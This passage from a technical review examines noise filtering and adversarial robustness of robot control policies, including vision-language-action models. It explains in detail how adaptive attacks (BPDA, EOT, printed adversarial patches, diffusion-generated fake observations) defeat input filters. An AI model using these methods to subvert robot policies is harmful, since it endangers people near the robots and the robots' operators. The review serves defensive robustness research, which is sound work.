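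A constant error $b$ does not shrink at all. The mean squared error of the average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the sensor also always reads 4 millimetres too far, averaging nine readings reduces the typical error only from 7.2 to 4.5 millimetres, and averaging more cannot bring it below 4. A slow drift acts like a constant error over any short window.

Errors that are partly shared fall between these cases. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

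$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\rho\right).$$

If the errors in different readings have a correlation of $\rho=0.25$, averaging nine readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 58% of its original value, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. Averaging more readings can never reduce it below 50%. This matters for blurring camera images, because many cameras already smooth the picture internally, which spreads each random error over neighbouring pixels and makes their errors correlated.

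Glare and dirt on the lens destroy information. A pixel saturated by glare records 255 in every frame, whether there is a cup or a table behind it. Noise alone can also produce a constant error at the ends of the brightness range. If a pixel's true value is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 levels, the camera records negative values as 0, so the pixel's average reading is about 4.

### The Kalman filter

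An average of past readings lags behind a moving arm. Unlike the average, the Kalman filter uses the record of the movement the robot's computer just commanded. It stores an estimate and a variance that measures its uncertainty, and updates both with every reading.

Suppose the filter estimates that an arm is 100 millimetres from its target, with a variance of 20 (a standard deviation of about 4.5 millimetres). A command then moves the arm 10 millimetres closer, so the filter predicts a distance of 90 millimetres. Motor error adds a variance of 5, bringing the total to 25. The filter compares this prediction with the next sensor reading, which is 98 millimetres, 8 millimetres more than predicted. The sensor's errors have a variance of 100.

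The filter then corrects the prediction by part of the difference. This part, the Kalman gain, depends on the predicted variance $P$ and the sensor's variance $R$:

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}=\frac{25}{25+100}=0.2 .$$

The new estimate is $90+0.2\times 8=91.6$ millimetres, and its variance is $(1-0.2)\times 25=20$. With a better sensor, whose errors have a variance of 25, the gain would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 94 millimetres.

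The variance is back at 20, so the gain stays at 0.2 as long as the error sizes stay the same. The filter then works like the exponential average with a weight of 0.2, except that it first accounts for the commanded movement. Without that step, the average would give 99.6 millimetres for an arm that is probably close to 90.

The Kalman filter estimates the robot's state with the smallest possible mean squared error if the movement and the readings depend linearly on that state. The errors must also be Gaussian, independent over time and zero on average, and the engineer must know their variances. If only the Gaussian assumption fails, the filter still has the smallest mean squared error of any method that combines the readings linearly.

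A constant sensor error violates these assumptions, and the filter does not detect it. If the sensor always reads 15 millimetres too far, the estimate for a resting arm is eventually off by the same amount. Its calculated standard deviation remains about 4.5 millimetres, because the formulas for the variance and the gain do not contain the readings. An engineer can add the offset to the list of unknowns, but the filter then needs a second sensor or a known reference position to distinguish the offset from real distance.

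Pixel values also fit the linear assumption poorly, because a moving gripper changes them in complicated ways. Engineers therefore usually apply Kalman filters to positions and speeds, including those computed from images.

### Filters learned inside the policy

A policy can learn the settings of such a filter during training. In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024) built Kalman filters into policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their layer converts past observations and actions into a control input, an internal observation and an estimate of that observation's noise. It then predicts and corrects each of the 128 numbers in its internal state separately, using the simple formulas above. Training adjusts the layer only to increase the reward, so nobody has to supply the noise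 variances.

In the main noise test, Luis and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the observations in nine simulated movement tasks, with a scale of 0.3 in seven tasks and 0.1 in the other two. The most useful comparison was between the Kalman policy and the same policy without the correction step, whose memory works much like a learned exponential average. The correction significantly improved performance over the nine tasks as a whole, while two other common memory designs, GRU and Mamba, brought no significant improvement. The Kalman policy was best, or about as good as the best, in five of the nine tasks.

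The benefit depended on the task. When Luis and colleagues varied the noise level in six of the tasks, the Kalman policy was the most robust in three. The version without the Kalman correction was more robust at making a two-legged figure run, and a transformer did better in two others but failed to learn the pendulum task. In a separate test with noise on both observations and actions, a four-legged robot walked worse with the Kalman correction. They suspect that this task would need more tuning because it has a larger set of observations.

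Two further noisy control tasks show how much of the benefit comes from having any memory at all. The highest possible score is 1.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.225 | 0.406 |
| Memory without Kalman correction | 0.528 | 0.639 |
| Memory with Kalman correction | 0.535 | 0.677 |
| GRU | 0.486 | 0.701 |
| Access to the true state | 1.000 | 0.946 |

On cart-pole, memory of past readings more than doubled the score. The Kalman correction raised the score by less than the statistical uncertainty. Some of the benefit of memory may be unrelated to noise, because several past readings can also be used to estimate speed. No other policy scored close to the one with access to the true state.

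The correction helped more when the policy could choose how many readings to take. In another experiment, the policy received noisy readings of a hidden number and had to decide whether the number was positive or negative. Each extra reading could carry a penalty. The Kalman policy requested more readings when the noise was stronger or the number was close to zero. At noise levels from its training range, it matched a policy that received the exact statistical estimate. With stronger noise than in training, it did worse than that policy but still beat policies with other learned memories.

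*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces jerky actions to two causes, noisy observations and a policy that reacts too steeply to small changes. It handles the noise with a different design, a Fourier filter layer. The layer splits a sequence of recent readings into slow and fast oscillations, multiplies each by a learned factor and adds them back together. For example, the readings 6, 4, 6, 4 consist of an average of 5 and an alternation of size 1. If the learned factor is one for the average and zero for the alternation, the layer outputs 5, 5, 5, 5.

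Noise that is independent from one reading to the next has the same average strength at every frequency, so a filter that keeps a quarter of the frequencies keeps a quarter of the noise variance, which halves the standard deviation. A drifting sensor produces mostly slow changes. The robot needs the slow part of the signal to follow its own movement, so the filter is unlikely to remove the drift.

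The second layer penalises steep reactions during training. Song and colleagues report that LipsNet++, which uses both layers, was the smoothest and most robust to noise of the methods they compared. In one noise test, the policy had to bring a simple simulated system to rest, and LipsNet++ fluctuated less than an ordinary network. In another, they added artificial noise to the readings of a physical mini-vehicle robot during a driving task. As the noise grew, the ordinary network's performance fell sharply, while LipsNet++ held up. Both layers reduce jerky actions, so this result can't be attributed to the filter alone.

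The physical test is valuable because the evidence for the Kalman layer comes from simulation. But added Gaussian noise is easier to filter than the errors of many real sensors, which may drift, drop out or grow with temperature. Neither experiment filtered camera images on a physical arm.

### Training on noisy input

Noise in the training data can make a policy average its inputs without a separate filter. Suppose a linear policy with weights $w$ must output $y$ for the input $x$, and training adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value. The expected squared error is

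$$(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights. If two sensors measure the same distance, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ give the same output on clean data, but the first pair passes on the full noise variance and the second only half, so training favours the average. With $n$ such sensors, averaging reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, as before.

A network's design can also increase its sensitivity to noise. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that pass their inputs through sine functions. These functions, called "learned Fourier features", do not filter the input. The networks learned faster than ordinary ones but performed worse under added observation noise, because training pushed the sine functions towards high frequencies.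 Weight decay, which penalises large weights much as the formula above does, partly corrected this.

Random noise is often not the main problem for image-based policies. Most of Patil and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policies tolerated it without a filter, so blurring the images would have prevented few failures and might have caused new ones.

### Changes in conditions

Changes in the camera's position and the robot's starting pose hurt VLAs far more than most changes in image quality. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven aspects of the simulated LIBERO tasks and tested ten models, several of them versions of OpenVLA. The table gives the drop in success in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

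| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Could a filter help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 37 | 78 | Not by smoothing |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 60 | 88 | No, the readings are correct |
| "Sensor noise" (blur and fog) | 40 | 20 | 15 | Partly, by restoring detail or contrast |
| Object layout | 30 | 20 | 24 | No, the readings are correct |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 | 15 | Partly, by evening out brightness |
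| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 | 33 | No |
| Background texture | 23 | 5 | 16 | Not by smoothing |

The camera could move to twice its original distance or around the scene over angular ranges of up to 75 degrees, so we can infer little from the average about the effect of a camera being knocked two degrees out of place.

A filter cannot help when the sensor readings are already accurate. When the arm starts in an unusual pose, the camera and joint sensors report it correctly, but the policy has not learned what to do from there. A displaced object causes the same problem. Fei and colleagues found that several models still performed fairly well when clutter was added but failed when the target object moved, and concluded that these models had memorised positions.

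The "sensor noise" category consists of motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and the warping effect of textured glass, and includes no random pixel noise. A smoothing filter would make most of these distortions worse. Two Gaussian blurs in a row act like one larger blur, whose standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If the lens blurs the image by 3 pixels and the filter by 4, the policy receives an image blurred by 5.

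Filters have a better chance against changes in lighting. Subtracting the image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation exactly removes a uniform change in brightness and contrast, which a blur lets through, as long as no pixel saturates. But LIBERO-Plus also changes the light's direction, colour, highlights and shadows, which affect each part of the scene differently. Normalizing the image this way can also mislead the policy when a large white object enters the picture and shifts the mean.

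To correct for a moved camera, software would have to redraw the scene from the old viewpoint. That requires the new camera position and the distance to every surface, and the software still cannot show what is hidden from the new viewpoint. A second camera is more useful. Under viewpoint changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs with its wrist camera, which moves with the arm, but a version trained without that camera succeeded in only 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

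Real disturbances often occur together, as when a robot moves to a dim room and its camera gets knocked on the way. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each condition. If two changes acted independently and each left 80% of the original successes, together they would leave 64%. The pairs generally left fewer successes than they would have if their effects were independent. A filter tested against one disturbance at a time may therefore look more useful than it would be in a real building.

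### Restoring damaged images

Some recent filters try to reconstruct the clean image instead of smoothing the damaged one. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) trains a separate network to repair images affected by lens dirt, electronic noise and lost parts of the signal before they reach an unchanged VLA. The paper reports that this works on two simulated benchmarks. It also proposes running the repair network only when needed, to preserve the policy's original performance on clean images.

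*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) includes a filter with such a switch. It searches each image for nearly black rectangles, fills them in from the surrounding pixels, and then smooths the whole image with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mostly with nearby pixels of similar colour and so preserves edges. The switch turns the repair on if the estimated noise is at least 12 brightness levels or the rectangles cover at least 3.5% of the image. The 300 test cases use noise of 24 or 36 levels and hide 8% or 16% of the image, so the damage is well above both thresholds.

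These rules closely match the damage in the test. A greasy fingerprint is not nearly black, so the search for rectangles would miss it. A matte-black box on the table might meet every criterion, and the filter would then paint over an object the robot needs to see. Even when the filter correctly detects damage, it fills the gap from the surroundings, which produces a plausible picture of the tabletop but leaves out a screw that was lying there.

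### Training on varied scenes

Training on varied scenes can help with changes that no smoothing filter can address. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, clutter, instructions and image quality. Success under viewpoint changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and under blur and fog from 78.6% to 89.3%. The training data did not vary the robot's starting pose, and success under changes to that pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

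The training and test cameras differed by only five degrees, and the image damage was of the same types with different settings. The 37-point gain therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle viewpoints near those in its training data, but not how well it would perform from an entirely new camera position. A filter has the advantage that an engineer can add it without collecting new data, as long as the policy tolerates the filtered images.

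Newer models have recovered much of the lost performance. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its world action model scored 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points more than π0.5. The model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with unusual starting poses, while no model in Fei and colleagues' benchmark table reached 50%. *ΔWAM* attributes its results to a training method that gives more weight to prediction errors that matter for the action, but acknowledges that this does not solve the problem of viewpoint changes or large rearrangements of the scene.

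How well a training method works can also depend on the pretrained model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its method with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With one pretrained model, the method solved 71 viewpoint tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With another, the counts were 31 and 28, so the method did not clearly improve on the baseline.

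## Do filters stop deliberate attacks?

Filters stop some deliberate attacks, mainly faint patterns that the attacker computed without accounting for the filter. JPEG compression and median filtering lose much of their benefit once the attacker includes them in the calculation. JPEG compression and blur hardly helped a vision-language-action model (VLA) against adversarial patches, even though the attacker had not prepared for either filter. Filters have protected image classifiers better, but only when the developers trained the network together with the filter and added random noise.

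### How to test a filter fairly

Let $\pi$ be the policy, $g$ the filter and $L$ the loss that the attacker wants to increase. An attacker who does not know about the filter looks for the perturbation

$$\delta_{\text{unaware}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\pi(x+\delta)\big).$$

An adaptive attack optimises the perturbation with knowledge of the defence it has to get through:

$$\delta_{\text{adaptive}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\pi(g(x+\delta))\big).$$

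In both tests, the policy receives the filtered image $g(x+\delta)$. The unaware test measures only whether one particular pattern survives the filter, so it provides little evidence about patterns designed to survive filtering. In the four-pixel example, reusing the old pattern made the filter look better than it was.

Projected gradient descent needs the gradient of the second expression. By the chain rule, this is the policy's gradient at the filtered image multiplied by the filter's derivative. For a blur, the derivative is a fixed matrix, so an adaptive attack is no harder to compute than an ordinary one. But the output of rounding is constant between thresholds, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and multiplying by it gives a zero gradient that leaves the perturbation unchanged.

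An attack that follows the gradient through the filter fails even when harmful perturbations are easy to find. With the four-bit rounding from the earlier section, the allowed levels are 17 apart. Pixel values of 104, 106, 108 and 110 all round to 102, so the gradient at 104 is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell that raising the value would help. But 112 rounds to 119, so an attacker who can raise the pixel value by 8 can raise the filtered value by 17.

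The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter when computing the policy's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a filter that changes its input only slightly, the simplest approximation is to treat the filter's output as equal to its input. If the policy's output rises with the pixel value, BPDA gives a positive gradient at 104. Four steps of two levels then take the value to 112 and over the threshold.

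Random filters need a different technique. If the filter adds fresh noise to every image, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $m$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$ of the filter:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L\big(\pi(g_{r_j}(x+\delta))\big).$$

Suppose the gradient computed for each pixel value includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation four times the size of the true gradient. A single draw gives the right sign for about 60% of the values. In the linear model from earlier, a pattern with 60% of its signs right achieves only 20% of the worst-case change. Averaging 64 draws raises the share of correct signs to about 98% and the achieved change to 95%. The attack then takes 64 times as much computation, which matters for an attacker who has to perturb live video but much less for one who prepares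 a fixed pattern in advance. The same averaging works against policies that are themselves random, such as diffusion policies.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made this kind of testing standard. It showed that defences can appear strong merely because they leave the attacker without a useful gradient, an effect called gradient masking, and that these defences fail once the attacker approximates the gradient. Filters are especially prone to this because rounding, sorting and added noise all interfere with gradients.

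An adaptive attack can also be badly designed, so a filter that withstands one may still fail against another. One sign of a badly designed attack is that a thorough search does less damage than a quick one, since the thorough search should find perturbations at least as harmful.

A complete test measures the robot's success rate under five conditions: clean images without the filter, clean images with the filter, attacked images without the filter, filtered images under an attack designed without knowledge of the filter, and filtered images under an adaptive attack designed to defeat it. Without the rate for filtered clean images, a filter that removes an attack but itself causes the robot to fail looks the same as one that removes nothing.

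### Attacks on world-model agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in front of robot-control agents against both unaware and adaptive attacks. The benchmark covers four world-model agents from the Dreamer family. Each agent encodes a small camera image and combines it with a learned memory of what came before. An actor chooses the action from this internal state, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow.

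The agents differ mainly in how training shapes their features. Dreamer learns to reconstruct the image. R2-Dreamer learns to avoid redundant features, Dreamer-InfoNCE learns to tell matching pairs of features from non-matching ones, and Dreamer-Pro groups images around learned prototypes.

Ten of the 20 simulated tasks come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm presses buttons, slides plates or opens windows. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite and include walking, balancing a pole on a cart, and catching a ball in a cup. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of MetaWorld runs and averaged 859 to 943 points out of 1,000 on the Control Suite.

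The attacker knows the agent's weights and can change every pixel within an L-infinity budget, using either one or ten gradient steps. Five versions of the attack have different objectives. One pushes the actor's action distribution away from the clean one, and another makes that distribution more spread out. A third lowers the critic's estimate. A fourth shifts the agent's internal state, which has a random part $z_t$ and a deterministic memory $h_t$, by maximising $\|\Delta z_t\|^2+\|\Delta h_t\|^2$, where $\Delta z_t$ and $\Delta h_t$ are the differences from the clean values.

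The agent predicts its next state before processing the new image, and the fifth attack exploits this. It maximises the mismatch between the prediction $p(z_t)$ and the corrected estimate $q(z_t)$, which includes the image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures this mismatch and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues score an agent under each attack by its average performance across the range of attack budgets, where 1 means perfect performance at every budget. If success falls in a straight line from 100% at zero budget to 0% at the largest budget, the score is 0.5. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent on average.

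| Goal of the perturbation | MetaWorld | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Different actions | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Less certain actions | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower estimated value | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shifted internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Mismatch with prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the attack on the critic did the most damage in 32 and the attack on the certainty of actions in 28. It is surprising that the critic attack was so strong, because the critic does not choose the robot's actions. A likely explanation is that the actor and critic share the same internal state, so a perturbation that makes the critic predict a very low return probably also makes the actor choose actions suited to a different situation.

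Dreamer-Pro was the weakest agent on both benchmarks. On MetaWorld, it scored only 0.63 under random noise, so optimised attacks don't explain all of its weakness.

The attacks also transferred between agents on the one reaching task where Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this. Patterns made using Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the average score of the other three agents to about 0.24, and patterns made using Dreamer lowered it to about 0.45. An attacker could therefore do serious harm without the target's weights, at least when the agents share most of their design, as these four do.

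### When the attack is not constant

The benchmark also varied which images the attacker could perturb. This matters for temporal filters, which work best when most of the recent images are clean. The table shows R2-Dreamer's score on four Control Suite tasks, averaged over the five attacks, for budgets up to 0.12, nearly four times the usual 8/255.

| Images attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
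| First half of the run | 0.71 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 |
| Every second image | 0.74 |
| Every fourth image | 0.93 |
| Every sixth image | 0.95 |

The agent scored 0.96 with random noise in every sixth image, which we can treat as roughly its undisturbed score. If damage were proportional to the number of attacked images, the agent would score about 0.74 with half of them attacked and 0.85 with a quarter attacked. The results for half the images are close to 0.74, but attacking every fourth image did much less harm than expected. Three clean images in a row are apparently enough for the agent to correct itself.

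Early attacks do more harm, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute to errors that remain in the agent's memory. The robot's physical state could also explain the difference. A pole that falls in the first half of a run is still down in the second, even if the agent's memory has fully recovered.

These results are discouraging for a temporal filter, because it would work best against infrequent perturbations, which the agent already tolerates well. The median of five successive images can remove a perturbation applied to every fourth image, because at most two of the five are attacked. When the attacker perturbs every second image, three of the five may be attacked, and the median may then fail to remove the perturbation.

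### How much performance the filters recovered

To measure a filter's benefit, Zhang, Tan and colleagues compute the share of the lost performance that it restores:

$$\text{Rec}=\frac{R_{\text{filtered}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}} .$$

Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the agent's score without an attack, $R_{\text{attacked}}$ its score under attack without a filter, and $R_{\text{filtered}}$ its score under attack with the filter. A recovery of 1 means that the filter restores clean performance, and a negative value means that it makes matters worse. The adaptive gap is the average recovery under unaware attacks minus the average recovery under adaptive ones:

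$$\text{Gap}=\overline{\text{Rec}}_{\text{unaware}}-\overline{\text{Rec}}_{\text{adaptive}} .$$

Suppose an agent scores 900 on clean images and 300 under attack. With a filter, it scores 660 against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, so the filter recovers $(660-300)/(900-300)=0.6$ of the loss. Against an adaptive attacker, who takes the filter into account, the agent scores 360, so the filter recovers only 0.1. Of the 0.6 recovery, 0.5 depended on the attacker not knowing about the filter.

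A filter that was nearly useless from the start can still have a small gap. If its recovery falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the gap is only 0.02. The recovery score also becomes unstable when an attack does little harm. If the agent scores 900 on clean images, 880 under a weak attack and 860 with the filter, the recovery is −1, although the filter lowered the score by only 20 points. Averaging recovery over weak and strong attacks can therefore make a slightly harmful filter look very harmful.

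Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested JPEG compression, median filtering and Gaussian noise as defences on eight of the 20 tasks. JPEG compression and median filtering restored the most performance against attackers unaware of the filter. They also lost the most benefit when attackers used BPDA and EOT to optimise the perturbation through the filter. Gaussian noise lost less, but it restored little performance against either kind of attacker and sometimes reduced it.

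Filtering helped most when the arm had to slide a plate and least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that a plate remains recognisable after compression or filtering, but the same processing damages the thin pole whose angle the agent has to judge. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 3 by 3 median filter deleted a line one pixel wide. Balancing also leaves little time to correct an error. A filter's average recovery over many tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will help on any one of them.

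Recovery also varied between agents, and Dreamer-Pro's average over four Control Suite tasks was negative. Zhang, Tan and colleagues think that filtering may move an image's features across the boundaries between the agent's learned prototypes, but they did not isolate this mechanism.

The experiment added filters to agents that were already trained, so recovery may have been incomplete partly because the filtered images looked unfamiliar to them. Retraining might fix that part of the shortfall. But the adaptive attack was fairly weak. It took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. A longer or better-tuned attack might reduce the recovery further.

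### Blur and compression against patches

A patch is harder to filter out than a faint pattern because it can use the full range of brightness. If a patch alternates between black and white and a filter removes 90% of the contrast, the remaining pattern still deviates from grey by about 13 levels, more than the usual limit of 8 levels for a faint perturbation.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested two filters against such a patch. Their attacker sees only the first part of a run (30 images in the filter tests) and must then choose one patch for the rest. The attack first uses the VLA's attention, the internal weights that link words to parts of the image, to find the region most relevant to the instruction. It then optimises the contents of a 42-by-42-pixel patch, about 3.5% of the image.

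The optimisation is designed to move the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. To bend the path, it samples 100 possible directions of movement, chooses the one that would add the sharpest curve, and steers the policy's actions towards it. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor.

On the LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of runs with this patch. Three older attacks, limited to the same 30 images, caused failure in 55% to 59%. The filters changed little:

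| Filter | Failure rate with patch |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 79.2% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 2 | 80.2% |

Wang and colleagues do not describe recomputing the patch for either filter, so the attack was not adaptive. This strengthens the evidence against a filter that failed, because an attacker who prepared for that filter would do at least as well.

So much of the patch gets through because blur weakens broad patterns less than fine ones. If the radius of 2 is the standard deviation in pixels, the earlier formula gives 67% as the share of strength left in a ripple that repeats every 14 pixels, the width of one of the policy's image tiles. A ripple as wide as the patch keeps 96%.

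A blur is a low-pass filter: it keeps slow variation and removes fine detail. This is therefore a direct test of low-pass filtering on a visuomotor policy, but it lacks a failure rate for blurred images without a patch. In the *Phantom Menace* simulations, even the mildest ultrasound blur made OpenVLA fail almost completely. The blur itself might therefore have caused some of the failures in the 80.2%, in which case it removed more of the patch's effect than the table suggests. The robot would still fail just as often, but a policy retrained on blurred images might then benefit from the filter. Retraining would not help if the blur leaves the patch intact.

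In tests with a physical arm, an 18-centimetre printed version of the patch, mounted facing the camera, also cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. Wang and colleagues did not test the filters in these trials.

### Rounding to learned values

In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained the policy with the filter in place. Their filter is a refined version of bit-depth reduction. For each input, such as a joint angle, it learns a short list of typical values and replaces every reading with the nearest one. The values are closer together where readings are common, whereas ordinary rounding spaces them evenly. The lists usually had 8 or 16 entries for joint readings and 4 for pixels.

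Suppose a filter rounds each reading of a joint's angle to the nearest learned value, which can be 0, 10 or 20 degrees. A reading of 12 becomes 10, and still does if an attacker shifts it by up to 2 degrees. A reading of 14.5 also becomes 10, but a shift of 0.6 degrees can push it past the midpoint at 15, and it then becomes 20. The filter therefore removes most small perturbations but magnifies those that cross a midpoint. Using fewer learned values leaves fewer midpoints and gives more protection, but with too few the policy can no longer distinguish states that need different actions.

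The policy learns while the lists are still changing, so early lists may not suit a skilled robot's movements. Luu and colleagues therefore update the lists slowly while the policy performs badly and faster as it improves. The filter increased training time by about 5%.

The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, including walking and balancing a pendulum, with performance scored from 0 to 100 over a range of perturbation budgets. Under random perturbations, the filter raised the average score from 82 to 88. The strongest optimised attack searches for perturbations that lower the policy's estimated reward, and under it the filter raised the score from 55 to 66. Across all three types of attack, evenly spaced rounding gained about 6 points and learned rounding about 11. An adversarially trained policy scored 77 without the filter and 80 with it, so most of its robustness came from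 training.

A filter's protection can end abruptly as attacks get stronger. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a policy with learned rounding scored 20.4 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 5/255, and −20.3 when the limit was 10/255. The filter stops helping once the attack can push many pixels over a rounding threshold.

It is unclear whether these attacks were adaptive. Luu and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent but do not explain how they passed the gradient through the rounding. They count the lack of a derivative among the advantages of such filters, but BPDA was designed to defeat defenses that rely on it. The attacks did far more harm than random perturbations, so they must have used a gradient that was at least partly useful, but it might have been computed as if the filter were absent.

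For robots with few sensors, a tester could find the most harmful input without gradients, at least for a single step. If a robot has 17 readings and the budget allows each to reach at most two learned values, the policy can receive at most $2^{17}=131{,}072$ different inputs at any one moment, and a computer can try them all. Trying every input is impossible for images, which have thousands of pixels.

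### Combining noise with a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) found in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* that two weak defences can work well together in image classification. They add Gaussian noise to each image and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, the edge-preserving average described earlier. They process images this way both when training the network and when using it.

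The argument for combining them concerns the shape of the region of misclassified images around a clean one. An ideal filter pulls an attacked image back towards normal images, but fails if the misclassified region comes very close to the clean image. Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, so it works when the region is thin and the image is likely to leave it. It fails when the region is large and compact. If a compact region has the volume of a sphere of radius $\rho$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the attack succeeds with probability at most

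$$1-2\,\Phi(-\rho/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. For $\rho=\sigma/2$ the limit is 38%, and for $\rho=2\sigma$ it is 95%. The argument about filters assumes one that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does.

The table shows a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with an L-infinity attack budget of about 8/255. The last column gives its accuracy under the adaptive attack that averages over the noise.

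| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | L-infinity attack | Attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The bilateral filter alone barely helped against the ordinary L-infinity attack or the attack with EOT, and accuracy stayed at about 1% under both. When combined with noise, the filter added about 7 points under the adaptive attack, far more than it added alone.

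The table also shows the warning sign described above. The ordinary L-infinity attack did more damage than the one-step attack on the unprotected network, as expected, but slightly less when noise was added. The noise was evidently disrupting the attack's search. Averaging over the noise cut the combined defence's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%, so testing with only the ordinary attack would have overestimated the protection by almost a factor of two.

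The defence also improved networks that had already been adversarially trained. One such network classified 64.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. When noise and filtering were used both in training and afterwards, its accuracy rose to 73.1%, or 70.9% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness. Its accuracy on clean images did not fall.

The largest network that Stalder and colleagues trained scored 74.3% under ordinary AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the previous best model. It scored 73.0% under the EOT version, which averages over the network's random step. The previous best model has no random step, so the fairer comparison is 73.0% against 73.7%, which puts the new network slightly behind. The new network used about a third of the training computation.

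Stalder and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that computes the perturbation on filtered images without the noise. The defence still helped against this attack, but its especially large advantage at budgets above 8/255 disappeared. They suspect that gradient masking had produced that advantage.

These are the best results for simple filters against adaptive attacks, but they do not apply directly to robots. The network has to learn with the noise and the filter from the start, so adding the method to a finished policy would mean retraining it. The large networks used up to 100 passes of the bilateral filter on tiny images, and a robot would have to run those passes on larger images within every control cycle.

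### Filters that reconstruct the image

A more powerful filter estimates the clean image. Diffusion-based cleaning does this with a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The filter adds some random noise to the attacked image, which masks the perturbation. The network then removes the noise step by step, which should leave a realistic image of the same scene without the attacker's pattern.

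Such filters are difficult to attack because the attacker has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists the obstacles: the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow out of control, the calculation needs a lot of memory, and every run uses different random numbers. These obstacles make harmful perturbations harder to find, but do not show that they are rare. *DiffAttack* addresses the obstacles by adding a loss at intermediate steps, so that the attack also distorts the intermediate reconstructions. Kang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier adaptive attacks on image classifiers.

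A filter for a control policy can also use past observations. A defence called DMBP uses them to reconstruct the current image. Another, DP-DQN, combines a diffusion filter with a policy trained to be pessimistic about what it cannot see. Both looked strong against perturbations within an L-infinity budget. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the defences looked strong because such perturbations barely change the meaning of an image. With a budget of 15/255, the noise is obvious but a pedestrian at a crossing is still visible, so a filter that removes the noise recovers the information the policy needs.

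The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model to create false but realistic images. The model learns to predict the next image from the preceding images and actions. The attacker steers generation towards images that make the policy choose an action with low expected reward. A further step keeps each image realistic by reducing the error that a network trained only on genuine images makes when reproducing it.

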